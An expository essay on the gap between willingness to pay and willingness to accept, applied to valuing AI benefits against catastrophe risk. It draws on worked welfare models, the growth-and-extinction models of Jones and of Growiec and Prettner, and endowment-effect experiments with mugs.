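# Willingness to pay and willingness to accept in trading AI benefits against catastrophe risk

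## What it means to pay for AI safety or to accept AI risk

In 1980 the economist Richard Thaler published a pair of questions about a fatal disease. In the first, a person has a 1 in 1,000 chance of having the disease and names the most she would pay to remove that chance. In the second, she is healthy and names the least she would accept to take on the same chance. People name a much smaller sum in the first case, even though the risk of death is the same in both.

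Thaler first noticed the pattern as a graduate student at the University of Rochester in the early 1970s. His dissertation estimated the economic value of a human life in the usual way, by comparing wages across occupations with different rates of accidental death. Barberis (2018) recounts in *Richard Thaler and the Rise of Behavioral Economics* that Thaler one day thought to ask people directly how much they would pay to cut their probability of dying over the next year by 0.001, and how much they would need to receive to accept an increase of 0.001. Traditional theory predicted roughly equal answers, but people were willing to pay far less than they demanded. The 1980 paper also describes an example that involves no risk of death, in which a colleague would not sell a bottle of wine from his collection for $100 and would not spend more than $35 on a new one.

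The same two questions apply to advanced AI. One is how much of AI's benefits, such as higher incomes or better medicine, people would give up to lower the chance of a catastrophe, meaning an event that kills a large share of humanity or all of it. The other is how much benefit they would require to accept a higher chance. If the answers differ for AI as they do for Thaler's disease, no single figure describes how much AI risk the public will tolerate.

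### Two prices for one risk

Willingness to pay (WTP) is the most money or other benefits a person would give up for an improvement, such as a lower risk. Willingness to accept (WTA) is the least they would take in exchange for putting up with a worsening, such as a higher risk. The gap is the amount by which WTA exceeds WTP for the same change, and researchers usually report it as the ratio of WTA to WTP.

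Whether a change counts as an improvement or a worsening depends on the reference state, the situation a person treats as the starting point. This is often, but not always, the current situation. *Gain and Loss Domains and the Choice of Welfare Measure* (Knetsch, Riyanto and Zong, 2012) gives the example of motorists stuck behind an overturned truck. They regard the open road as normal, so they may well see the clearing of the debris as the end of a loss rather than a gain. The paper also borrows an example from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, in which Jack had 1 million yesterday, Jill had 9 million, and both have 5 million today. Jack is obviously the happier of the two.

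Preferences are reference-dependent when a choice between the same two outcomes changes with the reference point. *Loss Aversion in Riskless Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1991) builds a theory of consumer choice on this idea. It assumes that losses weigh more than gains (loss aversion) and cites experiments in which changing the reference point often reversed people's preferences.

Policy analysts value small changes in the risk of death using the value of a statistical life (VSL), the rate at which people trade money for such changes in their own risk, expressed per death avoided. The US Environmental Protection Agency's guide *Mortality Risk Valuation* gives this example. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 on average to cut their own risk of dying over the next year by 1 in 100,000, the VSL is $100 × 100,000 = $10 million. The group could expect one fewer death that year with that cut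 in risk.

EPA warns that the VSL does not show what anyone would pay to save a particular person from certain death. *Pricing lives for corporate and governmental risk decisions* treats it as a value per unit of risk. It applies to small changes in risk, which for EPA means up to 1 in 1,000 a year. These are mostly changes in a person's own risk, whereas a catastrophe would also kill her family and neighbours, and EPA notes that people often pay more for a measure that protects others as well as themselves. The VSL in the example is also based on WTP. Someone who demands more to accept a risk than she would pay to remove it has two VSLs, a higher one for accepting risk and a lower one for removing it.

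### Two worlds and four questions

Suppose there are two worlds, and World A has less AI, a lower risk of catastrophe and fewer benefits than World B. As an invented example, the yearly chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000 in A and 2 in 1,000 in B, and each person is $10,000 a year better off in B. A person can start in either world and give her answer in either benefits or risk, which makes four questions.

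1. Starting in A: what benefit would you demand to accept the added risk?
2. Starting in A: how much added risk would you run for a given benefit?
3. Starting in B: what benefit would you give up to remove the added risk?
4. Starting in B: how much risk reduction would you demand for giving up a given benefit?

The answer to question 1 is a WTA, and the answer to question 3 is a WTP. The answer to question 2 is the maximum acceptable risk, the largest added probability of catastrophe a person would accept for a stated benefit. The answer to question 4 is the smallest cut in risk that would make up for the lost benefit, which in effect compensates the person with safety instead of money.

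Medical researchers already use both units. In *Acceptable risks of treatments to prevent rheumatoid arthritis among first-degree relatives*, participants imagined that they had a 60% chance of developing the disease within two years and could either leave things as they were or take a treatment that cut the chance to 20%. The researchers held that benefit fixed and varied one side-effect risk to find the highest level each participant would tolerate, as in question 2. *Patient preferences for features of HER2-targeted treatment*, a study of advanced breast cancer, gives its results in benefits, as in question 1. To accept a rise in the risk of heart failure from zero to 15%, respondents required about 5.8 more months before their cancer progressed.

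To see that the four questions concern the same choice, write world A as the pair (b, r), where b stands for benefits and r for risk. World B is then (b + g, r + h), with g for the added benefit and h for the added risk. Let U be the person's welfare, which rises with benefits and falls with risk. Each question looks for the number that leaves her indifferent:

- Question 1, answer x: U(b + x, r + h) = U(b, r)
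- Question 2, answer y: U(b + g, r + y) = U(b, r)
- Question 3, answer z: U(b + g − z, r) = U(b + g, r + h)
- Question 4, answer w: U(b, r + h − w) = U(b + g, r + h)

These lines contain only the two worlds and the unknown. Each answer also determines which world she prefers. In question 1, she needs x to accept B's risk and B offers g, so she prefers B if g is larger than x. In question 3, she would give up at most z to remove the added risk, and going back to A means giving up g, so she again prefers B if g is larger than z. Similarly, in the risk questions, she prefers B if the risk she would accept, y, exceeds h, or if the reduction she demands, w, exceeds h.

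For someone whose welfare depends only on benefits and risk, these four conditions are either all true or all false, because each means that U is higher in B than in A. Her x and z need not be equal, because paying makes her poorer and compensation makes her richer. Economists call the part of the gap that arises this way the income effect. But x and z cannot lie on opposite sides of g, so if she would turn down B when starting in A, she would also leave B when starting in B.

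Reference dependence breaks this link. Suppose a person in A demands $15,000 a year to accept the added risk, but in B would give up no more than $6,000 a year to remove it. If she trades at a constant rate from each starting point, these two answers determine her other two.

| Question | Starts in | Her answer | What the other world offers | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Demands at least $15,000 | $10,000 more | Stay in A |
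| 2 | A | Accepts at most 1 in 1,500 of added risk for $10,000 | 1 in 1,000 of added risk | Stay in A |
| 3 | B | Gives up at most $6,000 | $10,000 less | Stay in B |
| 4 | B | Demands a cut of at least 1 in 600 for $10,000 | A cut of 1 in 1,000 | Stay in B |

In all four rows she keeps the world she starts in, whatever the unit of the answer, even though A and B are the same throughout. Tversky and Kahneman describe this kind of reversal, and no welfare function of b and r alone can produce it.

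The unit also matters because the scales have different limits. Compensation has no upper limit, so a person who holds that no amount would make the risk acceptable (a refusal) has no number to give in question 1. She can answer zero in question 2, and in question 3 she can offer everything she is able to give up, which is a large but finite sum. The same conviction will therefore affect the average very differently from one question to the next, and much depends on how the researcher handles people who will not trade. *Quantifying Preferences for CAR‐T Compared to Standard of Care*, a study of patients with the blood cancer multiple myeloma, shows the problem where the risk is death. Patients willing to trade benefit against risk would accept up to an 8% risk that the treatment itself killed them, in return for two more years before relapse with only minor limits on daily life. That figure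 excludes other patients in the study, who chose so as to keep the risk of death from treatment as low as possible.

Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, weighs the faster growth that AI might bring against the chance of human extinction and works out when to continue and when to stop. *What point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise*, an account by the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, describes a simple version with a 1% chance each year that AI ends the world, or about one in three over 40 years. People whose welfare rises with the logarithm of their consumption would accept that risk for a 50-fold increase in consumption. This answer to question 2 is fragile because, according to *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025), growth outweighs the risk in the model only if people have nearly logarithmic preferences or can expect AI to lengthen their lives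 a great deal.

Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.’s existential risk?*, instead takes the risk as already present and considers how much to spend on reducing it, as in question 3. According to *Some economics of artificial superintelligence*, he estimates that spending at least 1% of GDP a year to avert catastrophic risk from AI is worthwhile.

A person could accept a one-in-three gamble with extinction and also support a standing budget for safety without contradiction. The first is the most risk they would run for an enormous benefit, and the second is a sum worth spending to reduce a risk. Both are calculated from assumed preferences, not from measurements of what the public wants. A logarithmic welfare function also ranks A and B the same way whatever a person's starting point, so a model that uses one excludes the reversal in the table by assumption.

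### Welfare before the change and welfare after it

Economists classify these measures by the level of welfare they hold fixed. A compensating measure holds welfare at its level before the change. For a new neighbourhood recreation centre, an example from Knetsch and colleagues, the compensating measure is the most residents could pay without being worse off than they were without the centre. For an oil spill on the local shore, it is the least they would have to receive to be as well off as before the spill. An equivalent measure holds welfare at its level after the change. For the clean-up of a spill, it is the sum that would make people as well off with the dirty shore as they would be with a clean one.

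Whether a measure is called compensating or equivalent therefore depends on which change is under discussion. For the move from A to B, such as a government's decision to let companies deploy more powerful systems, questions 1 and 2 hold welfare at its level before the move, so their answers are compensating measures. Questions 3 and 4 hold welfare at its level after the move, so their answers are equivalent measures. For the move from B to A, such as an agreed slowdown, the labels are reversed, and the answers to questions 3 and 4 are compensating measures while the answers to questions 1 and 2 are equivalent measures.

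The size of the sum depends on which state of the world sets the welfare level, not on how the sum is labelled. In the equations of Knetsch and colleagues, the same formula gives the sum that compensates people for a spill and the sum they would accept to go without a clean-up, because both keep people as well off as they would be with a clean shore.

Knetsch and colleagues argue that this should be the world people regard as their reference state, whether or not they live in it. The stuck motorists would then value clearing the road at what they would demand to go without it, not at what they would pay a tow truck. Similarly, a person who lives in B but regards A's level of safety as normal would value removing the added risk at the compensation she would need to go without that measure, which is her WTA. Her neighbour, who has come to regard B as normal, would value the same measure at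 what he would pay. Which of them has the better claim is disputed.

### Why a large gap matters

Suppose that everyone in a country has the preferences in the table. If a pollster describes A as the present and B as a proposal, she will find that the public rejects more AI, because people want $15,000 to bear the added risk and the proposal brings them only $10,000. If a second pollster describes B as the present and A as the proposal, he will find that the public rejects a slowdown, because people would pay only $6,000 for the extra safety and the slowdown costs them $10,000. Both pollsters record the answers accurately, but the wording of the survey determines the result whenever the added benefit is between $6,000 and $15,000. The wider the gap between those two amounts, the more policies this affects. The ratio of the two amounts here is 2.5, which is not extreme. A review of about 200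 studies, cited by Knetsch and colleagues, found a slightly higher median.

Cost–benefit analysis runs into the same difficulty. A policy passes the standard Kaldor–Hicks test if those who gain from it could compensate those who lose and still come out ahead, and if the losers could not pay the gainers enough to drop it. Hammitt (2015) points out in *Implications of the WTP–WTA Disparity for Benefit–Cost Analysis* that these two conditions can conflict, and that a conflict is more likely when WTA and WTP are far apart. He adds that in many cases the people who receive the benefits also bear the costs. With the invented numbers, this is true of everyone, and neither move passes the test. The move from A to B fails because $10,000 does not cover the $15,000 that people demand, and the move from B to A fails because it costs $10,000 for a safety gain worth $6,000 to them, so the test favors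 whichever world people are already in.

Analysts have mostly avoided the problem by using WTP for everything. Knetsch and colleagues suggest that this may have decided the outcome for air pollution in the Los Angeles basin. Economists valued the benefits of controlling the pollution by what residents would pay for fewer illnesses and symptoms, and the costs appeared to exceed the benefits. The conclusion might have been different if they had asked what compensation residents would demand to keep breathing the dirty air, but nobody can tell without estimates of WTA.

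A regulator who applied the habit to AI would face the same uncertainty about B. If a catastrophe means certain death for the person in the table, her WTP of $6,000 for a change of 1 in 1,000 implies a VSL of $6 million, and her WTA of $15,000 implies one of $15 million. At the lower VSL, the added risk in B costs each person $6,000 a year, less than the $10,000 of benefits, so the regulator approves B. At the higher VSL, the risk costs $15,000 a year, and the regulator rejects B.

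## How large a gap standard economic theory predicts

Standard theory leaves out loss aversion, the best-known psychological explanation of the gap, but WTA can still exceed WTP because of the income effect. This effect is tiny for most purchases but can be enormous when survival is at stake. Some standard models imply that no amount of money would compensate people for accepting a risk above a certain level.

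### Small changes in ordinary goods

Analysts often value a price change by the area under a demand curve, which ignores the income effect. The economist Robert Willig showed in 1976 that in a wide range of cases this shortcut comes close to both the compensating and the equivalent measure, so the two measures must also be close to each other. Randall and Stoll (1980), in *Consumer's surplus in commodity space*, extended the result from prices to quantities, such as the size of a park. Their approximation is:

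WTA − WTP ≈ ξ × M² / Y

Here M is the value of the change, ignoring the income effect, and Y is the person's income. The term ξ is the percentage by which her value for an extra unit of the good rises when her income rises by 1%. If she earns $50,000, values a larger park at $100 and has a ξ of 1, the gap is $100² / $50,000, or 20 cents.

The income effect produces a large gap only if people have unusual tastes. Suppose a homeowner would demand $250 to lose her sea view, while a neighbour with the same tastes and income but no view would pay $100 to get one. If the homeowner is paid $250 and loses the view, she is as well off as before, so she would pay up to $250 to get it back. She now differs from her neighbour only in having $250 more, so that money must explain why her WTP is $150 higher, a rise of 60 cents for each extra dollar. Hardly anyone would spend 60 cents of every extra dollar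 on a view, so a WTA 2.5 times the WTP for such a good needs another explanation.

### Goods that money cannot replace

Hanemann (1991), in *Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, showed that the size of the gap also depends on whether the good has close substitutes. He expressed ξ as the income elasticity of demand for the good divided by its elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily the things money buys can replace it. If the good has a close substitute, the elasticity of substitution is large and the gap nearly vanishes. For example, someone giving up a tin of coffee needs little more than the shop price in compensation, because she can buy another. As the elasticity of substitution approaches zero, ξ grows without limit, and WTA can be infinite even though WTP can never exceed what the person has.

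In experiments, substitution seems to explain some of the gap but not all of it. Shogren, Shin and Kliebenstein (1994), in *Resolving Differences in Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, found that willingness to pay and willingness to accept converged for candy bars and coffee mugs but stayed apart for a reduced health risk, even after repeated rounds of trading. *Experiments on the Difference between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (1993) reports that offering a substitute narrowed the gap but left a significant difference. Substitution can also predict more extreme answers than loss aversion does. In the models that *Loss of Substitutability* compares, imperfect substitution leads people to demand infinite compensation under standard theory but finite compensation under loss aversion.

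Unlike a tin of coffee, survival has few if any close substitutes. If death were certain, no sum would compensate a person for her own loss, because she would not be alive to spend it. She could still leave the money to her children if she died from an ordinary risk, but not if a catastrophe killed everyone.

When death is possible but not certain, she keeps the money if she survives. Whether any sum is large enough for her to accept the risk then depends on how much she would benefit from more money.

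### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative, not estimates of anyone's actual preferences. They use a calibration from Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the working-paper version of his model of growth and extinction. He starts from a value of statistical life (VSL) of about $10 million for a 40-year-old with 40 years left to live, which makes a year of life worth about $250,000. Annual consumption per person in the United States is around $40,000, so a year of life is worth about six times that.

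One welfare function that fits this ratio is u(c) = 7 − 1/c, where c is yearly consumption and equals 1 today. A year of life now gives a welfare of 6, and being dead gives zero. Marginal utility at today's consumption is 1, so the year is worth six units of consumption, as in Jones's calibration. Welfare from a year of life stays below 7 however rich the person becomes.

Suppose she faces a one-off risk d that everyone dies at once. If nothing happens, her consumption stays constant for the rest of her life. To accept the risk when she is safe, she needs a new level of consumption c′ that satisfies

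(1 − d)(7 − 1/c′) = 6, which gives WTA = c′ − 1 = 6d / (1 − 7d).

To remove the risk when she already faces it, she would let her consumption fall to the level that satisfies

7 − 1/c′ = 6(1 − d), which gives WTP = 1 − c′ = 6d / (1 + 6d).

To accept a 10% risk, she needs a welfare of 6 / 0.9, or 6.67, in the years she survives. That requires 1/c′ to be one third, so her consumption must triple. If she already faces the risk, her expected welfare is 5.4. She would be equally well off without the risk if 1/c′ were 1.6, which is a consumption of 0.625. She would therefore give up as much as 37.5% of her consumption to remove the risk, but would need at least 200% more consumption to accept it.

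| One-off risk | WTP, share of yearly consumption | WTA, share of yearly consumption | WTA/WTP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.60% | 0.60% | 1.01 |
| 1% | 5.7% | 6.5% | 1.1 |
| 5% | 23% | 46% | 2.0 |
| 10% | 37.5% | 200% | 5.3 |
| 14% | 46% | 4,200% | 92 |
| Above 14.3% | 46% to 86% | No amount | None |

At the risks safety regulators usually deal with, the gap is too small to matter. At a 1% risk it is still modest, and Randall and Stoll's formula predicts it almost exactly, with ξ at about 2.2. At a 10% risk the formula gives a gap of 78% of consumption, less than half the true 162.5%, because it is meant for small changes.

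If the risk of extinction is above one in seven, or 14.3%, no amount of consumption can compensate her. Even infinite consumption would give her a welfare of only 7, and a six-in-seven chance of 7 is worth exactly the 6 she already has. Someone with these preferences who says in a survey that no benefit could justify a 20% risk of extinction is right about her own interests, so researchers should not treat every refusal as a protest or a mistake.

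Her maximum acceptable risk is 7.7% for a doubling of her consumption and 13% for a tenfold rise, and no increase would make her accept more than 14.3%. That limit is lower for people who are better off to begin with. If everyone has the same welfare function, it is 28.6% for a person who consumes half as much as she does and 7.1% for a person who consumes twice as much. Jones likewise expects poorer people to be more willing to risk their lives for higher living standards.

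The table compares two people with equal consumption, one safe and the other exposed to the risk. Suppose instead that one person accepts the 10% risk in return for triple consumption, and somebody then offers to remove the risk. She would pay up to two units, the same amount she received as compensation. Her WTP has risen from 0.375 to 2 because she is richer, so even this wide a gap between WTP and WTA does not produce the reversal between worlds A and B.

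### The shape of welfare

WTA depends heavily on the assumed welfare ceiling of 7. Economists describe the shape of a welfare function by its coefficient of relative risk aversion, γ, which measures how fast extra consumption loses value. The worked example has a γ of 2, so doubling a person's consumption cuts the value of her next dollar to a quarter. With logarithmic welfare, which has a γ of 1, doubling her consumption only halves that value, and welfare has no ceiling.

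If a year of life is still worth six times consumption, the logarithmic utility function is 6 + ln c. The person accepts a 10% risk if her consumption rises to the c′ that solves (1 − 0.1)(6 + ln c′) = 6, an increase of about 95%. To remove the same risk, she would pay about 45% of her consumption. The same method gives the other rows below.

| γ | WTP to remove a 10% risk | WTA to accept a 10% risk | Risk above which no rise in consumption compensates |
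|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 51% | 78% | None short of certain death |
| 1 (logarithmic) | 45% | 95% | None short of certain death |
| 2 | 37.5% | 200% | 14.3% |
| 3 | 33% | No amount | 7.7% |

WTP falls only from 51% to 33% across the whole range of γ, while WTA rises from less than a year's consumption to infinity. An economist who is unsure about γ can therefore estimate roughly what the person would pay to remove the risk, but can say very little about what she would demand to accept it.

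Jones's one-in-three gamble with extinction depends just as heavily on γ. People choose how long to run an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year at a yearly risk of 1%. As they get richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to their consumption, and they stop when it is worth ten times a year's consumption, the ratio of growth to risk. With logarithmic welfare they stop after 40 years, when consumption has risen 55-fold and the total risk is about one in three. With a γ of 2 they stop after four and a half years, when consumption has risen by 57% and the total risk is 4%. If the yearly risk is 2%, they never switch the AI on with either function.

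The 55-fold rise is the point at which people would choose to stop, but they would accept that much risk for a smaller rise. By the method above, a person with logarithmic welfare would take the one-in-three gamble to raise her consumption to about 19 times its present level.

In a richer version, Jones makes the risk a single event and lets consumption grow at 2% a year without AI. With a γ of 2, people accept a risk of at most 4.9% if AI raises growth to 10% a year, and at most 7.1% if it makes consumption infinite overnight. The 7.1% limit is half the 14.3% in the worked example because ordinary growth would eventually bring people close to the ceiling anyway, so AI adds less.

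Longer life raises the acceptable risk more than any amount of wealth does. If AI also halves the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, doubling life expectancy to 200 years, the acceptable risk rises from 4.9% to 29% with a γ of 2, and from 1.9% to 26.5% with a γ of 3. Extra years are not subject to the ceiling on utility from consumption because, as Jones puts it, they are "in the same units" as the risk. People who would not accept the risk for any amount of money might still accept it for a cure for ageing. Surveys that offer higher incomes could therefore find a very different tolerance for the same danger than surveys that offer better medicine, even among people with no loss aversion.

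Economists disagree about the right value of γ. Much of the economic literature uses values above 1. Jones points out that with a γ of 1 or less, people would accept any risk short of certain annihilation in return for infinite consumption, which he finds unappealing. But Lashkari (2023), in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, infers a lower γ from research on the VSL. In models like Jones's, a 1% rise in consumption raises the VSL by a percentage equal to γ plus about one sixth. Empirical studies put that percentage between 0.5 and 1, which implies a γ of 0.3 to 0.8 and no ceiling. The worked example, by contrast, implies that the VSL rises more than twice as fast as consumption.

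Lashkari's point is a reason not to treat 14.3%, or any similar figure, as a known limit. It does not show that there is no limit, because the studies cover small risks and present-day incomes, and a ceiling would matter most at levels of consumption that nobody has experienced.

All these models also treat a 10% chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person's own chance of dying is the same in both cases. Jones notes that many people consider the risk of extinction worse, which would lower the risk they accept.

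### Where the straight-line method goes wrong

Policy analysts usually skip the welfare function and multiply the risk by the VSL. Jones opens his 2025 paper on AI safety spending with this calculation. A 1% risk times $10 million gives a WTP of $100,000 per person, which is more than annual US GDP per person, about $85,000. Spread over 40 years, $100,000 is $2,500 a year, or about 6% of the $40,000 of consumption in his earlier calibration. In the notation of the worked example, this straight-line method values every risk at 6d.

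The straight-line figure, 6d, always lies between the true WTP and WTA. Paying makes a person poorer, so each further dollar reduces her welfare by more than the last, and she stops before 6d. A person who is compensated gains less from each further dollar and enjoys the money only if she survives, so she demands more than 6d. For a 1% risk the error is small. If 6% of consumption a year corresponds to $100,000, WTP is about $94,000 and WTA about $108,000. For a 10% risk, the straight-line method gives $1 million, while WTP is $625,000 and WTA is $3.3 million. For risks above one in seven, the method still gives a finite price for accepting the risk, though she would refuse any sum. Above one in six, it implies she would pay more than everything she consumes to remove the risk.

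These figures assume that she can spread the money over her lifetime. Jones values her remaining life at about 180 times her yearly consumption, so a 1% risk is equivalent to losing 1.8 years of consumption. If she had to pay within a single year and could not borrow, she would give up at most 64% of that year's consumption to remove the risk, assuming a γ of 2. If she were instead paid within a single year and could not save, no payment would persuade her to accept the risk, because even unlimited spending would raise that year's welfare only from 6 to 7, and she needs a gain of 1.8. A survey therefore has to specify whether it is offering a one-time bonus or a permanent rise in income.

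Jones gets his results from a model of how much to spend when money removes only part of the danger, not from the multiplication. In his baseline, half of a 1% risk is removable, and spending a year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable half. A straight-line approximation gives optimal spending of 40% of GDP each year for ten years, but the exact solution is 15.8%, because people value their remaining consumption more as they give it up. For a risk half as large, the two methods give about 10% and 8.3%.

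He also ran 10 million simulations with different values for the risk, the effectiveness of spending and the value of life. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs, mostly because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. A high WTP for safety therefore justifies a large budget only if spending can reduce the risk.

### Paying out of a much richer future

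In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) estimate a far higher WTP. They calculate what share of consumption a benevolent planner would give up every year, forever, to eliminate the risk of extinction from an AI that has already taken over the economy. With logarithmic welfare, 30% annual growth and a 3% discount rate, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. For a 1% risk of immediate extinction and a further 1% risk after 50 years, the share is about 25%, and it stays above 10% for all the growth and discount rates they consider.

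The same 10% risk led to a WTP of only 45% in the logarithmic example above, partly because the person in that example expects no growth, whereas the planner is protecting a future in which consumption grows by 30% a year. The rest of the difference comes from the value of life today. The results that Growiec and Prettner tabulate match a calculation in which present consumption is about 47,000 times subsistence, the level at which they set welfare to zero. With logarithmic welfare, that makes a year of life worth about 11 times yearly consumption before any growth, compared with Jones's six. This is high but not absurd, so the WTP figures are reasonable estimates for someone who expects AI to make the world extraordinarily rich.

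Their figures for acceptable risk are harder to defend. With a γ of 1.5, which they regard as realistic, and the same growth and discount rates, the planner would develop AI only if the chance of immediate extinction were below 0.28%. Under Jones's calibration, a person with the same γ who expected no growth would have a limit of 25%. Most of the difference comes from the choice of units. With present consumption at 47,000 times subsistence, a γ of 1.5 makes a year of life worth about 430 times yearly consumption. For someone who consumes $40,000 a year, that is $17 million, compared with Jones's $250,000. The 0.28% limit therefore reflects a value of life far above any that regulators use, and it is weak evidence of how much danger people would tolerate.

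Growiec and Prettner urge caution about their results. They use one parameter for both how people spread consumption over time and how much existential risk humanity should accept, and nobody knows whether those two attitudes are related.

### When the decision can wait

The calculations so far assume that people know the odds and must decide at once. Jinhua Zhao and Catherine Kling argued in 2001 that a perfectly rational person will show a larger gap when she is unsure what a good is worth, could learn more by waiting, and would find a trade hard to undo. By trading now, she gives up the chance to decide with better information. A buyer wants a discount to make up for that loss and a seller wants a premium, so WTP falls and WTA rises.

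Suppose a painting is worth $100 to a collector if it is genuine and nothing if it is a forgery. The odds are even, and an expert will determine which it is in a month. Waiting reduces her gain from a later trade by a fifth. If she had to decide today, she would buy or sell at $50. If she can wait, she will buy today only for less than about $17 and sell today only for more than about $83.

*Value and Outcome Uncertainty as Explanations for the WTA vs WTP Disparity* reports an experiment that supports this. The gap generally grew with uncertainty, and when people were unsure what the good was worth, the gap shrank if they had the option to re-contract. *Experimental Evidence on the Divergence Between Measures of Willingness to Pay* (Mueser and Dow, 1997) also links the gap to people's doubts about what a good is worth to them.

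The argument can matter a great deal for the decision to deploy a dangerous AI system. Suppose the person whose welfare is 7 − 1/c faces a risk that is either zero or 10%, with even odds. If she must decide now, the average risk is 5% and she demands 46% more consumption. If instead one year of testing would reveal the true risk, she has 40 years to live, and the same offer will stand after the test, she would demand about 185% more consumption to commit today. She would accept a doubling of her consumption if she had to decide now, but given the option, she would rather wait for the test even if it took up to 12 years. These figures ignore discounting and assume that nobody can undo the deployment.

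Growiec and Prettner think that last assumption is right, since they expect an AI takeover to be irreversible, with no room for trial and error. Jones also accepts that delay may be best for as long as it lowers the risk. But the argument also requires that waiting be informative and possible, and either condition may fail. Lashkari observes that information about a likely disaster arrives alongside the decision to adopt, so some of it may come only from using the systems. Growiec and Prettner describe competitive pressures that push firms to hand decisions to AI, and a country that holds back while its rivals go ahead would bear much of the risk without the benefits. If a person believes either that tests would reveal nothing or that others will deploy anyway, her WTA falls back toward 46%.

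The argument fits the removal of an existing risk less well. Someone already living with a dangerous AI system remains exposed until she acts, unlike the collector waiting for the expert, and a catastrophe would end her chance to decide later. She can also cancel most safety spending if it proves unnecessary. The option to wait would lower her WTP only if the measure were hard to reverse, such as dismantling an industry, and the danger were slow to arrive. For AI, then, the chance to learn mostly widens the gap by raising the benefits people demand before they accept the risk. A respondent who turns down a generous offer may only be declining it for this year, and a survey can check this by stating whether the offer will still be open once the tests are done.

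## Laboratory experiments on the gap and its causes

Standard theory predicts almost no gap between WTA and WTP for a coffee mug, which is cheap and easy to replace. But in most experiments sellers demand about twice what buyers offer. Thaler called this the endowment effect, meaning that people value a thing more once they own it. Economists still disagree about what causes the gap, and their explanations lead to different predictions about AI.

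### Sellers, buyers and choosers

Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990), in *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*, gave a mug that sold for $6 at the campus bookstore to every other student in a class of 44 at Cornell University. Students with a mug marked whether they would sell at each price on a list, and students without one marked whether they would buy at each price with their own money. Because seating determined who got a mug, the two groups should have valued the mugs about equally, and about 11 of the 22 mugs should have changed hands. The experimenters ran the market four times and picked one round at random to count. Between one and four mugs sold in each round. The median seller wanted $5.25 every time, while the median buyer offered $2.75 in the first round and $2.25 in the other three.

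The same students had already traded tokens that the experimenters redeemed for cash at a value printed on each student's form. Theory predicted 11 trades in each of those markets, and the students made 12, 11 and 10. They evidently understood the forms, and neither the effort of trading nor a habit of haggling had stopped them from trading tokens. In a later version with 59 students, the experimenters drew the price at random, so students could not influence it by misstating what the mug was worth to them. The median seller still asked $5.75, and the median buyer offered $2.25.

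A seller differs from a buyer in two ways, since she owns a mug and does not have to spend anything. To separate the two, Kahneman and his co-authors added a group of "choosers", who had no mug and decided at each price whether they would rather receive a mug or the money. Choosers and sellers both go home with either a mug or the cash, so they differ only in that sellers already have the mug.

| Median price | Sellers | Choosers | Buyers |
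|---|---|---|---|
| 77 students, Simon Fraser University | $7.12 | $3.12 | $2.87 |
| 117 students, University of British Columbia | $7.00 | $3.50 | $2.00 |

Sellers valued the mug at least twice as much as choosers did, and no income effect can explain that. Kahneman and colleagues concluded that most of the gap comes from reluctance to give up the mug and little from reluctance to spend money. The first row fits this conclusion well. In the second row, choosers valued the mug 75% more than buyers did, so reluctance to spend seems to have mattered there too.

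The paper also describes an earlier experiment by Knetsch that used no money. Students in one class received a mug and could swap it for a bar of Swiss chocolate, students in another received the chocolate and could swap it for a mug, and students in a third chose between the two. Of those who started with the mug, 89% kept it. Of those who chose freely, 56% took the mug, and of those who started with the chocolate, 10% swapped it for the mug. This is the nearest laboratory counterpart to worlds A and B, because every class had the same two possible outcomes and most people kept whichever they started with.

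Free bargaining did not remove the effect. In another experiment, one student in each of 35 pairs won a chocolate bar, and the partner could try to buy it. Without the effect, about half the bars should have changed hands. Only seven did, although 29 of the same pairs had just agreed on a price for a ticket worth $2 more to one partner than to the other. The initial entitlement can therefore determine who ends up with the good, even when the parties are free to make a deal.

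### What loss aversion predicts

Chapman, Dean and colleagues (2023), in *Willingness to Accept, Willingness to Pay, and Loss Aversion*, set out the usual explanation as a formula. Let G be the value of the mug when a person simply receives it, and let λ be the weight she gives a loss relative to an equal gain. If a dollar is always worth the same to her, then:

- A seller loses the mug and gains money, so she needs WTA = λG.
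- A buyer gains the mug and loses money, so she pays until λ × WTP = G, which gives WTP = G/λ.
- A chooser gains either the mug or the money, so her price is G.

The ratio of WTA to WTP is then λ². With a loss weight of 2 and a mug worth $3, the seller asks $6, the chooser's price is $3 and the buyer offers $1.50, so the ratio is 4. But people may not feel routine spending as a loss. If only giving up the mug counts as a loss, the buyer offers $3 and the ratio is 2.

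The choosers' prices help distinguish these cases. At Simon Fraser, the sellers' price was 2.3 times the choosers' price, and the choosers' price was only 1.1 times the buyers' price. These ratios are close to what a loss weight of 2 on the mug alone would predict. At British Columbia, the two ratios were 2.0 and 1.75, which suggests that the buyers there felt the payment as a loss.

Other versions of the theory predict smaller gaps. In a model by the economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin, people care about an outcome itself and about whether it is a gain or a loss. If they give both concerns equal weight, a loss weight of 2 produces a ratio of only 1.5 for a lottery ticket.

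A loss weight of 2 is therefore about right for mugs but far too low for Thaler's question about a fatal disease. Kahneman and his co-authors report that people in Thaler's study demanded 10 to 100 times as much to accept the risk as they would pay to remove it. Producing that ratio would require a loss weight of about 3 to 10 if people felt both sides of the trade as losses, or 10 to 100 if they felt only one side as a loss. Either people weigh the loss of safety far more heavily than the loss of a mug, or something other than loss aversion affects their answers about death.

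### Whether training removes the gap

Many experiments ask people to state a price under a rule that is easy to misunderstand. The experimenter draws a price at random, and a buyer who offered at least that much for a mug gets it and pays the drawn price, not her offer. Her best strategy is to offer exactly what the mug is worth to her. If it is worth $5 and she offers $4, she will miss a bargain when the drawn price is $4.50. But in ordinary life people do well to offer low and ask high, and if they bring that habit into the laboratory, they will produce a gap even if owning the mug doesn't change its value to them.

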